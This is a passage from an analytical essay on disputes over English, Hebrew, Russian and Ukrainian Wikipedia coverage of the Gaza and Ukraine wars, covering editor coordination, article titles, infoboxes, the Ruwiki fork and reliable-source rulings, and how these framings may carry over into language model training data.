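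The ADL also noticed that some of the 30 editors worked for six to eight hours at a stretch and asked whether somebody was paying them, but it had no evidence of payment. They could also be volunteers, since retired people and obsessives have long written a good deal of Wikipedia.

The Wikimedia Foundation responded that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions. The historian Shira Klein has criticised an earlier World Jewish Congress report that made similar complaints about Wikipedia. In 2024 she compared the Hebrew and English editions' coverage of the Gaza war and said that the distortions were in the Hebrew edition, not the English one. But in 2023 she and Jan Grabowski, another historian, had published a study of how a small group of editors distorted English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland. Their study shows that a few persistent people can distort a topic for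 years, whether or not anyone can prove that they coordinated.

### What the bans left in place

The ADL's follow-up, *Damage Done* (2026), focused on the text that remained in articles rather than on who was editing them. Israel National News (2026), summarising the findings in October, reported that 91 percent of one banned editor's work was still live on six prominent articles, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war". Nobody had systematically reviewed what the banned editors had written. By the ADL's measure, coordinated activity had fallen by about 95 percent since the first report. The ADL credited outside scrutiny, including pressure from Congress. The bans must also account for part of the fall, since six of the original 30 editors could no longer edit in the area.

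The 91 percent figure needs to be compared with the survival rate of text by editors in good standing on the same six articles. If the rates are similar, the figure only shows that most text on Wikipedia stays in place. If the other editors' text survives at 60 percent, the gap needs explaining. The reason a passage survives is also unclear. Other editors may have found it accurate, or they may have disliked it but decided that removing it wasn't worth another month of argument.

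The ADL also identified 19 accounts that were still active in the area, eight from its original list and 11 new ones. The 11 new ones had made the most recent edit on roughly six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of the 19 had edited. The ADL treated this as control of the pages' current text, but the latest edit may only correct a date and leave earlier editors' work in place. Its finding that editors had defended a sceptical framing of sexual violence on October 7 through at least 89 reverts is more telling, because reverts show people actively keeping a version in place, though not whether the sources supported it.

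Tech for Palestine responded in November 2026 with the opposite accusation. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), the coalition counted 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence the encyclopedia since 2001, nine of them still active, and said that no claim in either ADL report had survived its checks. The coalition is defending itself, and its list shares a weakness with the ADL's. It counts both public editing courses and CAMERA's secret recruitment of editors as efforts, although they differ greatly in how far they broke the rules.

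Tech for Palestine has a fair point that its campaign was small. It says the 260 edits were spread over eight months and that none were in the core articles on the conflict. The ADL attributed more than a million edits on related articles to its 30 suspects, about 4,000 times as many. If Wikipedia's coverage of Israel changed, the Discord channel can't have been responsible for much of the change.

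Tech for Palestine's wider verdict is much less convincing. The Arbitration Committee did ban people for misconduct outside the site, so at least that part of the ADL's account is correct. The coalition also argued that the ADL had not identified "a single false fact" in the articles. Even if that were true, it would not address the ADL's better examples, which concern emphasis and omission rather than errors.

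Heavy, like-minded editing doesn't prove coordination, but it is a reasonable ground for looking further. The distinction is essential for Wikipedia because its rules forbid secret recruitment but allow editors to share an opinion. Coordination makes no difference to a language model trained on the text, because a snapshot of the "Hamas" article has the same paragraphs in the same order whether 30 coordinated editors or one person arranged them. Whether text survives after its editor is banned therefore matters more to what models inherit than who coordinated with whom. The ADL's 91 percent figure, despite its limits, suggests that some contested wording stays in place long enough to appear in many snapshots.

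### Reverts after the invasion of Ukraine

English Wikipedia's "Russian invasion of Ukraine" was the second most viewed article of 2022, with more than 50 million views, which made it an obvious target for propaganda. Russia has run influence campaigns on social media for years. For *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), Kurek, Budak and Gilbert conducted interviews between October 2023 and January 2024 with 13 experienced editors of articles on the war to find out whether Russia had done the same on Wikipedia.

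The interviewed editors all agreed that both Russia-aligned and Ukraine-aligned accounts had caused a great deal of disruption. New accounts mostly filled talk pages with abuse and unhelpful criticism. Experienced editors did more damage, because they knew the policies well enough to misapply them in their side's favour. One interviewee compared the result to "trench warfare". But the interviewees saw no conclusive evidence of a state operation, and none of the obvious signs of coordination that they associated with some other disputed topics.

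This is decent evidence that no crude Russian campaign overwhelmed the English articles, but weaker evidence that there was no campaign at all. Kurek and colleagues asked editors what they had perceived, and did not search the edit histories for hidden links between accounts. A competent operation would try to look like ordinary editing, so the editors might not have noticed it. The researchers approached 22 editors who had kept working on the subject and whose talk page contributions seemed constructive. Ten agreed to take part and suggested three more. The sample was therefore unlikely to include anyone who had left in disgust during the first month or been banned.

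The interviewees thought that English Wikipedia had coped better than social media. It had ruled out most Russian state media as sources before the invasion, and it extended the requirement that editors have 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old to the whole topic, as it had done for only four others. The editors agreed that this reduced disruption without ending it. The remaining work was tedious, and several said they were burnt out.

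Dammak and Lemmerich, whose research Kurek and colleagues summarise, studied articles on the war in the English, Russian and Ukrainian editions. They found that the share of edits that other people reverted rose in all three during the first week after the invasion of 24 February 2022, then returned to normal within two weeks. They suggested that new restrictions and growing agreement had both helped.

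A developer who copied these articles in the first days of the war might therefore have captured a sentence that lasted an hour, while a copy from mid-March would probably have contained more stable wording. This gives some support to the idea that a war article can have a frame stable enough for a model to learn. If the calm came from agreement among editors, the surviving text had the support of people who had argued over it. But if it came mainly from the restrictions, some of the people who objected could no longer edit the page.

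## Titles, opening sentences and categories

Much of the arguing over a war article concerns its title, its first sentence, and the categories that group it with other articles. Readers see the title and first sentence first, and other websites and databases copy all three. But a language model may never train on some of them, because developers usually remove parts of a page before training on it.

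### Why editors fight over so few words

An editor writing forty paragraphs about the war in Sudmark can report Norland's reasons, Sudmark's losses and the points that historians dispute, but the article's title has to name the event in a few words, such as "Norland invasion of Sudmark" or "Norland–Sudmark border conflict". The title also appears in search results, lists and links from other articles, where many people see it without opening the page.

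Under Wikipedia's policy on titles, editors should use the name most common in reliable sources, even if it implies a judgement, as "Boston Massacre" does. If no name is common enough, they should write a neutral description. An article's first sentence usually defines the subject, and search engines often display it under the title.

To add an article to a category, an editor types a line of markup in the article. The software then lists the article on the category's page, and the category may itself belong to a broader one. Suppose editors file the market strike under "Massacres by Norland", which is in the category "War crimes by Norland". A program that follows the categories upwards will count the strike as a war crime, even if nobody wrote that in the article. A category can't have a footnote or a qualification, so Wikipedia's guideline asks editors to keep categories neutral and generally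 uncontroversial.

An infobox is the panel at the top of many Wikipedia articles, with labelled fields such as date, location, belligerents and result. Editors fill in the fields, and the labels make them easy for software to read. DBpedia, a public database that began in 2007, extracts infobox fields and categories from Wikipedia so that other programs can search them. A search of such a database for every battle with the result "Norland victory" returns a list of battles, without the paragraphs about historians' doubts that Norland had won.

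### What is left in the training text

Wikipedia's snapshots contain wikitext, the markup that editors type. Developers usually use a program to convert it to plain text. These programs differ, but they typically produce the results below.

| Part of the article | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Title | Stays, often as the first line |
| Opening sentence, body text and headings | Stay |
| Links | The visible words stay, but the destination goes |
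| Infobox and other tables | Go |
| Footnotes | Go |
| Warning banners | Go |
| Categories | Go, or stay as bare names at the end |

Removing footnotes from the training text can change an article's framing. If an editor writes "The strike was a massacre" and names Sudmark's government as the source only in a footnote, the model trains on an unattributed statement. Writing "Sudmark's government called the strike a massacre" keeps the attribution in the training text. Removing a banner that warns of a neutrality dispute also makes contested text look the same as settled text.

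Categories reach training data less predictably. At least one widely used cleaned copy of Wikipedia, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, drops infoboxes but leaves category names as bare lines after the last paragraph. Developers also collect Wikipedia pages from general copies of the web, and the programs that clean those pages may keep or delete infoboxes.

Placement at the top of a page has less effect on a model than on a human reader, because standard pretraining gives an error on a word in the first sentence the same weight as an error on a word in the last. The title has more influence because the model can use it to predict the text that follows, up to the limit of how much text the model processes at once. Titles and first sentences also gain influence when other pages copy their wording.

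### A rescue and a massacre

On 8 June 2024, Israeli forces rescued four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza. Gaza's health ministry counted 274 Palestinian dead, while the Israeli military put the number below 100. According to Al Jazeera's *Wikipedia war*, the English Wikipedia page on the raid was first titled "Nuseirat operation" and was renamed "2024 Nuseirat rescue operation" within the hour. Other editors then created a separate article, "Nuseirat refugee camp massacre".

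Calling the Nuseirat event a "rescue operation" in a title defines it by its aim and leaves out the people it killed, while "massacre" defines it by those deaths and condemns whoever caused them. An edit war followed, and both pages were soon under extended confirmed protection, according to The New Arab's *Wikipedia article on Israeli army's Nuseirat massacre in Gaza sparks edit war*. EMEA Tribune reported that some people on X complained that the only Wikipedia article among the top results in a Google search for "Nuseirat massacre" had "rescue operation" in its title. They could have made this complaint from the search results alone, without reading the article.

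In October 2024 editors agreed to merge the two articles, and someone proposed the title "Nuseirat rescue and killings". Supporters of "massacre" objected that only their word would make the title neutral. According to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Title Article “Nuseirat Rescue and Massacre”* (2025), which quotes mainly critics of the result, their sources included Oxfam, Doctors Without Borders, the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese, the EU's foreign policy chief Josep Borrell, Al Jazeera and +972 Magazine. Opponents replied that aid groups and UN experts shouldn't outweigh the mainstream news outlets that had avoided the word. One editor estimated that supporters outnumbered opponents by four or five, and the merged article became "Nuseirat rescue and massacre" in January 2025.

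The opponents had the better argument about the titles policy. If mainstream outlets mostly avoided "massacre", it wasn't the common name, and editors should have written a neutral description. "Rescue and killings" would have kept the deaths in the title without judging them. The article's opening paragraph supports this view, because it attributes the word "massacre" to "some sources" while the title uses it without attribution. But the supporters were right that "rescue operation" wasn't neutral either, since it omitted the deaths of far more people than the raid saved.

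The title doesn't prove that editors hold Israel to a special standard. English Wikipedia also uses "massacre" in the titles of articles about Hamas's attacks on the Nova music festival and Kibbutz Be'eri. A fair comparison would require checking how often reliable sources use the word for each event.

Critics also suspected that supporters had recruited each other. Screenshots from the Tech for Palestine server appear to show one of its leaders drawing attention to the "rescue operation" article on 11 June and discussing a "blitz team" to work on it. One member of the server, whom the Arbitration Committee banned in December 2024, took part in the later debate about the title. But as Jewish Journal acknowledged, this editor had joined the discussion of the "massacre" article before those messages.

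Editors later agreed to stop discussing the title from 8 December 2025 to 3 August 2026, according to JNS's *Wikipedia accused of anti-Israel bias for locking page title*, and Jewish leaders condemned the moratorium. Editors had paused debate over the title "Israel–Hamas war" for three months in 2024, but they rejected a similar pause for "Gaza genocide". A moratorium saves volunteers from repeating the argument every month. It also means that snapshots from those eight months will almost certainly have the same title, even if editors still disagree.

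When editors rename a Wikipedia article, the old title normally redirects readers to the new one, and links in other articles can keep displaying the old title until someone edits them. A single snapshot of Wikipedia may therefore contain "Nuseirat rescue operation" in one article and "Nuseirat rescue and massacre" in another.

### "Rule" in Hebrew and "war" in Ukrainian

In February 2021, Hebrew Wikipedia editors renamed their article on the Israeli occupation of the West Bank, replacing "occupation" with "rule". Israel has controlled the territory since 1967, so "rule" is accurate, but "occupation" also describes a legal status. In international law, an occupying power holds land temporarily and has duties towards the people who live there. "Rule" omits that status and could equally describe a government's control of its own country.

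An editor who wants equal distance between the parties could defend "rule", because Israelis and Palestinians agree on who is in control. The word is much harder to defend if views are weighted by their share of the scholarship, because the International Court of Justice, the UN and most legal scholars call the territory occupied. The English and Arabic editions differed on a related question in December 2017, after Donald Trump recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The English and Hebrew articles stated that the city was the capital, while the Arabic article stated that Israel claimed it as the capital and that it was in occupied Palestine.

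The Ukrainian and Russian editions of Wikipedia gave different titles to their articles on the war that began in 2014 in Donbas, eastern Ukraine. The Ukrainian title was "War in Eastern Ukraine" and the Russian title was "Armed conflict in Eastern Ukraine", according to a comparison by Kozyr and Dubina that Kurek and colleagues summarise. Stelmakh reported in *Wikipedia war against Ukraine* that the Ukrainian article was for a time the most viewed in its edition, with about 180,000 views in two months.

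Kozyr and Dubina saw an "informational struggle" between the two editions, but the titles alone are weak evidence of one. The Russian title used "armed conflict", which sounded less serious than "war". Lawyers use that term for wars of every size, though, so it didn't imply that there was no fighting. Neither title mentioned Russia, and that omission matters more than the choice between "war" and "armed conflict" for a reader trying to work out who was fighting whom.

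### The first sentence on October 7

In February 2026 an editor added the word "blockaded" before "Gaza Strip" in the first sentence of English Wikipedia's article on the October 7 attacks, which describes armed incursions from the territory. Few people objected until August. Editors opened a formal discussion on 11 September, and it was still going in early October, according to The Jewish Press' *Outrage Over First Line of Wikipedia's Oct. 7 Entry* (2026).

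Editors argued about whether the first sentence should mention the blockade, not about whether it existed. The editor who opened the discussion called it necessary context for a non-specialist, cited the historian Rashid Khalidi, and compared including the word to noting that the Warsaw Ghetto uprising opposed an oppressive regime. An opponent replied that "the word suggests justification" and that some readers would imagine a complete stoppage of food. Alyza Lewin of the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, said that editors had added it to try to justify the massacre.

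"Blockaded" suggests a cause, and its place in the first sentence makes it very prominent. That would be easier to defend if the sentence also reported what the attackers did to people. In a recent version of the October 7 article, the first paragraph mentions no deaths or hostages, whereas the first sentence on Nuseirat includes the number of Palestinians killed. Leaving out the deaths and hostages is a more serious fault than using the disputed word. The second paragraph of the October 7 article does describe Hamas "massacring civilians in 21 communities", in Wikipedia's own voice.

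Other websites can keep a sentence after Wikipedia's editors have changed it. The Washington Times, a conservative American newspaper, has a topic page on the attacks that reproduces and credits a version of Wikipedia's opening. That version also uses "blockaded", although the rest of its wording differs from the recent version. The Wikipedia article links the phrase to a separate page about the blockade, but a plain-text copy omits the link.

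### Victories and perpetrators

An infobox has even less room to express doubt than a first sentence. In April 2024, on Wikipedia's *Talk:2023 Hamas led attack on Israel*, editors argued over whether the infobox should give the result of the October 7 attacks as a victory. One thought that victory and defeat didn't apply to attacks on civilians, and pointed out that the infobox on the September 11 attacks doesn't record a win for al-Qaeda. Another replied that October 7 had been a legitimate military operation. A recent version of the October 7 infobox gives no result, but the one for the attack on Nir Yitzhak, a kibbutz Hamas raided the same day, records a "Palestinian victory".

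The same problem arose in a table of battles in Gaza. *Wikipedia Declares Hamas the Victor in Nearly Every Battle Against Israel*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, found at least a dozen battles listed as a "Palestinian victory", a "Hamas victory" or an "Israeli withdrawal". After the table spread on social media, an editor deleted the results, suggesting that the table give information from the sources instead of labelling each battle a victory or a loss. The headline exaggerates a little, because "Israeli withdrawal" only describes what the troops did. The article's complaint that the results lacked trustworthy sources is more serious.

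Kurek and colleagues, summarising earlier research, note that editors of the article "Russian invasion of Ukraine" disagreed about whether to list countries that had supplied Ukraine with military equipment as belligerents. Including them would have made the invasion look like a war between Russia and the West, which is how Russia's government likes to describe it.

The choice of infobox fields can also frame an event. Israeli forces rescued two hostages from Rafah in February 2024, four months before the Nuseirat raid. An infobox on the Rafah raid gives "Airstrikes, massacre" as the type of attack and lists the Israeli Air Force as "Perpetrator". The Nuseirat raid was similar and killed more people, but its infobox gives the rescue as the "Objective" and lists the forces under "Executed by". A program that collected data from both infoboxes would probably record one raid as a crime and the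 other as a military operation.

### Ruwiki

Editors can change a frame across a whole encyclopedia by rewriting only a small part of it. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, founded Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that went online in June 2023. Its editors revise the copied articles to comply with Russian law.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares about 1.9 million articles on the fork, Ruwiki, with their originals on Russian Wikipedia, using data from May to September 2023. An article was an unaltered copy if its latest Ruwiki version appeared in Russian Wikipedia's edit history. Ruwiki's editors had changed the other articles, and the researchers compared each of these with the last version that the two sites had in common. They didn't examine articles that Ruwiki's editors had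 written from scratch.

Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75 percent, but the originals drew 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views. The editors focused heavily on the war, changing 77.5 percent of the articles that software linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

Many of the category changes moved places from one country to another:

| Category | Change | Articles |
|---|---|---|
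| Villages of the Donetsk People's Republic | Added | 621 |
| Urban-type settlements of the Donetsk People's Republic | Added | 213 |
| Russian military formations that participated in military operations in Ukraine (since 2022) | Added | 115 |
| Articles with edit notice about caution when editing | Removed | 5,042 |
| Persons subject to sanctions in connection with the conflict in Ukraine | Removed | 1,412 |
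| Temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine | Removed | 920 |

Russian-backed separatists proclaimed the Donetsk People's Republic in Donbas in 2014. If a village's article moves from the category "Temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine" to "Villages of the Donetsk People's Republic", the village has changed countries in a database, even if the article's text stays the same. The most commonly removed category is less interesting because it only marked articles that editors should handle with care.

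Some edits to the text were just as short. Ruwiki's editors changed the location of a bay in the Dnipro delta from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia". The original article on a man named Vladimir Samokish attributed the international sanctions against him to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ruwiki's version mentions the sanctions but not the reason for them. This omission changes the frame without making the sentence false, whereas the edit to the bay asserts a border that most of the world rejects.

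About 44 percent of the changes that the researchers classified concerned the war: 24 percent involved territory, 11 percent terminology and 8 percent sanctions. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o mini, summarise the edits to each article in at most 40 words. A program grouped the summaries into eight clusters, and the model named the clusters and checked whether each summary fitted its cluster. Only 78 percent fitted at first, but 92 percent did after the model reassigned those that didn't. Because the same model wrote the summaries, named the clusters and judged the fit, the 44 percent is an estimate. But the category counts show a similar pattern and don't depend on the model's judgement.

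*Modeling Linguistic Imprints of War Propaganda in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2026) examines the wording of the edits in 13,048 of these war-related articles. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of word frequencies differs from another. Each word contributes its frequency in the first text multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that frequency to its frequency in the second. If "war" made up 0.4 percent of the words in the original and 0.1 percent in the copy, it would contribute 0.004 × log₂(4), or 0.008 bits. The words with the largest contributions are the most distinctive of the original.

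About a fifth of the original's most distinctive words named the war directly, such as "invasion", "war" and "aggression". None of Ruwiki's most distinctive words did, and 14 percent were euphemisms or words that went with them, as in "special military operation". Ruwiki's editors deleted the direct words more often than they replaced them. They also restored Soviet names, such as Krasnoarmeysk ("Red Army") for a district that Ukraine had renamed Pokrovsk in 2016. Vestel and Degaetano-Ortlieb chose articles that already had war-related changes, about 0.7 percent of the 1.9 million, so the percentages describe the kinds of edits but not how common they were.

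Medeyko has announced a plan to train language models on Ruwiki, according to Trokhymovych and colleagues, who cite his June 2023 interview with the Russian news site Lenta.ru. They did not test a model trained on Ruwiki. Training on plain text would leave out some of the editors' work, because nearly half of the changed articles differed only in elements such as formatting, references, tags and media.

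Ruwiki could still provide a good test of whether models inherit an encyclopedia's framing. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on Russian Wikipedia and one on Ruwiki's version of the same articles, and ask both who governs Donetsk or why a person is under sanctions. More than 97 percent of the articles would be the same, so a consistent difference in the answers would almost certainly come from the edits. Researchers could then add the same newspapers and websites to both sets of training data to see whether the difference persists when the encyclopedia is only a small part of the data.

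## Rulings on which sources count as reliable

Ruwiki's editors changed the framing of the war one article at a time, but editors of English Wikipedia can affect hundreds of articles with a single decision about a publication. The neutrality policy weighs views by their prominence in reliable sources, so if editors decide that a newspaper is unreliable on a war, the newspaper's account loses most of its weight in every article about that war.

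### How editors grade a publication

Anyone who doubts a publication's reliability can raise the question on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public discussion page. Editors usually settle the larger disputes with a request for comment. Since 2018 they have recorded the results on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, known as the perennial sources list. It covers about 880 websites and uses five grades to rate them.

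| Grade | What an editor may do |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite it for facts |
| No consensus | Cite it with care, depending on the topic and the claim |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | Not cite it for facts, with few exceptions |
| Blacklisted | Not link to it without special permission, usually because of spam |

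A biased publication can still be generally reliable if it checks its facts and corrects its mistakes. Editors can also limit a grade to one topic or period. In 2017, the Daily Mail became the first publication they deprecated, for a reputation that Wikipedia's deprecated sources page summarises as "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Editors can still use deprecated sources in some cases. For example, Wikipedia's perennial sources list allows them to cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, for its own opinions but not for facts.

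After a ruling, an editor still has to find each citation to the publication and then replace it with a better one, attribute the claim to the publication or delete the sentence. The ruling makes this much easier, because the editor can point to the list instead of arguing about the publication again on every talk page. Articles still change gradually, so a snapshot from a month after a ruling may contain most of the old text.

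### From a ruling to a sentence

Suppose Norland denies bombing a market in Sudmark and blames a stray Sudmark missile. Twenty publications have covered the explosion, and each reports one of the two explanations as fact. How much weight Wikipedia gives each explanation depends on which publications its editors count as reliable.

| Publications counted | Blame Norland's air force | Blame a Sudmark missile | Share blaming Norland |
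|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Without deprecated state outlets | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Without generally unreliable tabloids and blogs either | 10 | 2 | 83% |

If all twenty publications counted as reliable, the article would have to attribute both explanations. With only twelve left, editors could reasonably write "Norland's air force bombed the market" in Wikipedia's own voice and add that Norland denies it. Someone could still argue that the two reliable publications that disagree make the dispute serious. If editors later downgraded those two, all the remaining publications would blame Norland, even though nobody had found new evidence about the explosion.

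The count also depends on the publications having worked independently. Editors treat reports by the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse as reliable wherever they appear, so several of the newspapers counted may be printing the same story. If eight of the ten that blame Norland used one agency report, there would be only three separate accounts against two, and the share would return to 60 percent.

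If the excluded publications often get their facts wrong, the article is better without them. But if editors excluded them because of what they report about this war, the ruling determined the outcome before anyone counted the sources. People still disagree about which of these reasons explains the ruling on the ADL.

### The Anti-Defamation League ruling

Before 2024, editors rated the ADL as generally reliable, with a note that some considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. On 7 April 2024, an editor opened a request for comment on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, with separate parts on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, antisemitism and the ADL's database of hate symbols. For the conflict, editors could choose between generally reliable, additional considerations, generally unreliable and deprecated. About 120 editors took part. They wrote more than 650 comments and nearly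 67,000 words, according to The Wikipedian's blog post *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?*

Editors who wanted a lower grade objected that the ADL had started counting many pro-Palestinian protests in its annual audit of antisemitic incidents. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that they also cited remarks by the ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, who had called student protesters Iranian proxies and compared the keffiyeh, a Palestinian headscarf, to the swastika. The ADL's defenders replied that news organisations rated reliable on Wikipedia regularly cite its figures. They argued that the critics had shown the ADL was biased but not that it had published false information.

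In June an administrator closed the part on the conflict and rated the ADL generally unreliable. The administrator found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation without retracting it, "to the point that it taints their reputation for accuracy and fact checking" on the subject. The administrator also criticised the ADL for habitually conflating criticism of Israel's government with antisemitism.

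Three editors closed the other two parts, and The Signpost's *In the media* (2024) printed their full statement. They extended the low grade to antisemitism where it overlaps with the conflict, such as when the ADL labels pro-Palestinian activists antisemitic. On antisemitism unrelated to Israel or Zionism, they found too little argument against the ADL and concluded that it "can roughly be taken as reliable". The perennial sources list grades this topic "no consensus", which is harsher than their statement. They accepted the hate symbols database as evidence that a symbol exists, but not for details such as the symbol's history. They said bylines and more editorial review would answer most of the complaints about the database.

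The ADL kept the top grade on all other topics, including American extremist groups. Some news reports missed this. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency grouped the ADL with the National Enquirer and Newsmax. Editors have deprecated those two outlets, but they had not deprecated the ADL. *Wikipedia now labels the top Jewish civil rights group as an unreliable source* (Goldman, CNN) reported that editors had overwhelmingly called the ADL unreliable on antisemitism. The discussion of antisemitism was still open at the time, and the editors who closed it later reached a narrower conclusion. On 26 June the Wikimedia Foundation (2024) issued a statement to correct the coverage.

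The ADL called the ruling part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it. The ADL said its defenders had refuted every claim point by point, "but apparently facts no longer matter". Greenblatt told MSNBC that Wikipedia's process was "a bit of a black box" and argued that people should listen to Jewish groups about what antisemitism is. Forty-three Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation's trustees to overturn the decision. The Foundation replied that it doesn't control what volunteers write. The Forward reported that the Foundation hoped to help the groups understand how Wikipedia works.

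Greenblatt was wrong about the black box, since anyone can read the whole discussion and the reasons for the result, though few people will read 67,000 words. His argument about listening to Jewish groups is reasonable on how to define antisemitism, but it doesn't address the charge that the ADL had published false statements and left them uncorrected. The claim of point-by-point refutations does address that charge, and whether the ruling was fair depends largely on whether those refutations were right.

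James Loeffler, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, thought the ADL's leaders had gone further than most academic researchers in "blurring the distinction between anti-Zionism and antisemitism". He told CNN that the leaders' comments had heavily influenced the editors. He expected the ruling to be "a difficult blow" to the ADL's credibility but also an opportunity for self-reflection. He expected its staff to continue doing rigorous work. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported his warning that losing a trusted authority on antisemitism would increase polarisation.

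Loeffler's distinction between the leaders and the staff points to a weakness in the editors' case. A chief executive's comparison of a headscarf to a swastika, even if offensive, isn't evidence that the organisation has miscounted attacks on synagogues. The change to the audit is more relevant, because it affects what the published totals mean.

### State media, human rights groups and the Gaza Health Ministry

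Governments and armed groups own or fund many of the outlets that report on wars. In June 2025, the A and S–T pages of Wikipedia's perennial sources list showed very different grades for these outlets.

| Source | Owner, funder or type | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Russian state | Deprecated |
| TASS | Russian state | Generally unreliable, except for quoting Russian officials |
| SouthFront | Pro-Russian website | Deprecated and blacklisted |
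| Tasnim | Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Deprecated |
| Al-Manar | Hezbollah | Generally unreliable on controversial topics |
| Al Arabiya | Saudi state | No consensus |
| Al Jazeera | Qatari state | Generally reliable |
| The Times of Israel | Israeli news site | Generally reliable |
| Amnesty International | Human rights group | Generally reliable for facts |
| ADL | Jewish advocacy group | Generally unreliable on the conflict |

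Wikipedia editors can rate outlets funded by the same state differently. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, editors agreed that Sputnik publishes false or fabricated information. They stopped short of deprecating TASS, partly because it reliably quotes the Kremlin. An article on the invasion of Ukraine can therefore cite TASS for the reasons Vladimir Putin gave, but not to establish who shelled a town.

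Al Jazeera kept its top grade in 2024, although most editors seemed to agree that it was biased on the Arab–Israeli conflict. This is consistent, because a biased source can still be accurate. But Al Arabiya's entry recommends attributing its coverage of Saudi politics, while Al Jazeera's has no such advice about the Arab–Israeli conflict. An editor who applied the same caution to both would name Al Jazeera in the text as the source of its contested claims about Gaza, even when nobody had shown them to be false.

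Wikipedia's perennial sources list lets editors rely on Amnesty International for facts, but suggests that they sometimes use more neutral wording and consider attributing its opinions in controversial cases. An article could take a count of destroyed homes from an Amnesty report without adopting the word "genocide". Editors could have treated the ADL the same way by grading it "additional considerations". They gave it a harsher grade because, according to the list, it repeatedly made false and misleading statements and did not retract them. The list contains no similar complaint about Amnesty. The difference is fair only if the complaint about the ADL is accurate and editors examined both organisations equally closely.

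The Gaza Health Ministry is harder to classify because it belongs to the territory's Hamas-run government and also produces the main count of the dead. In March 2024, editors on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard debated whether articles on the war should use a piece from the Jewish magazine Tablet. In it, a statistician at the Wharton business school argued that the ministry had faked its figures. One editor thought using the piece would give its argument undue weight, because nearly all reliable sources disagreed. Another replied that nobody had proved the view was fringe. An editor who opposed using the piece also brought up the statistician's earlier work questioning climate research, which has no bearing on whether the Gaza figures were real.

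The editor who cited the other sources applied the neutrality policy correctly, but agreement among those sources is good evidence only if some of them had checked the figures. If a hundred newspapers repeat the ministry's total, there is still only one count. Giving the number and naming the ministry works well here because readers can then judge the source for themselves.

### Accuracy or politics

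Critics argue that these rulings give Wikipedia a political slant. Editors have downgraded Fox News on politics, the New York Post and the Daily Mail, while The Guardian and The Nation have the top grade. On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, they have ruled against the ADL, NGO Monitor and the Jewish Virtual Library but kept Al Jazeera and Amnesty. An editor could then weigh the remaining sources fairly and still produce a slanted article. The process can also become circular, because editors judge an outlet partly by whether it agrees with the outlets they already trust.

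Defenders reply that the grades reflect each outlet's record of accuracy and correction. Editors have also ruled against left-wing outlets such as AlterNet and Occupy Democrats, and against Al-Manar, Tasnim and the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen, all three of which are hostile to Israel. A column in The Forward argued that blanket accusations of a pro-Hamas cabal were hard to justify or prove.

A false story about Ukraine gives the defenders some support, though one story is a very small test. The New York Times traced the spread of a Russian fabrication that Volodymyr Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in Egypt. An editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard noted that most of the outlets that had published it already had low grades. The exception was the Middle East Monitor, which Wikipedia articles cited widely.

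Left-wing and right-wing outlets may make errors at different rates, so counting how many on each side have been ruled unreliable doesn't settle whether the rulings are fair. A fairer test would take claims about the conflict from the ADL, Amnesty and Al Jazeera, remove the publishers' names, and have people of different views check how many were false and how many the publisher had corrected. If the ADL did no worse than Amnesty, the critics would have a strong case against the 2024 ruling.

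The evidence about the overall mix of sources is better. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) scored news outlets on a scale from 100 percent left-leaning to 100 percent right-leaning. The most cited outlets in a group of heavily edited Wikipedia articles averaged 31 percent left-leaning. This supports the claim that Wikipedia's news sources lean left, at least by that measure, but doesn't show that the rulings caused the lean. Editors may cite these outlets because they publish a lot in English and don't charge readers.

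The perennial sources list also covers only some of the sources Wikipedia cites. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 12.7 percent of citations in a large set of Wikipedia articles went to sources that editors had graded generally reliable, and 2.9 percent to sources graded generally unreliable. Articles on current wars probably depend on the list more, because they rely heavily on news. Neither study reports separate figures for war articles, though the World Jewish Congress has counted sources in Arabic Wikipedia's coverage of the conflict.

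### What Grokipedia changed

On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its Grok language model writes, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Grokipedia isn't bound by Wikipedia's grades, so it offers a rough idea of what happens when an encyclopedia uses a different mix of sources. (Wikipedia's editors have since deprecated Grokipedia itself.)

In May 2026, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin published the largest peer-reviewed comparison of Grokipedia's sourcing with Wikipedia's, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). They took the 20,000 most edited articles on English Wikipedia and downloaded the 17,790 matching Grokipedia articles in November 2025. They then gave each pair a similarity score that combined eight measures of vocabulary, phrasing,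 meaning and style. About 34 percent of the pairs were very similar. In the other 66 percent, Grok had rewritten the article much more heavily.

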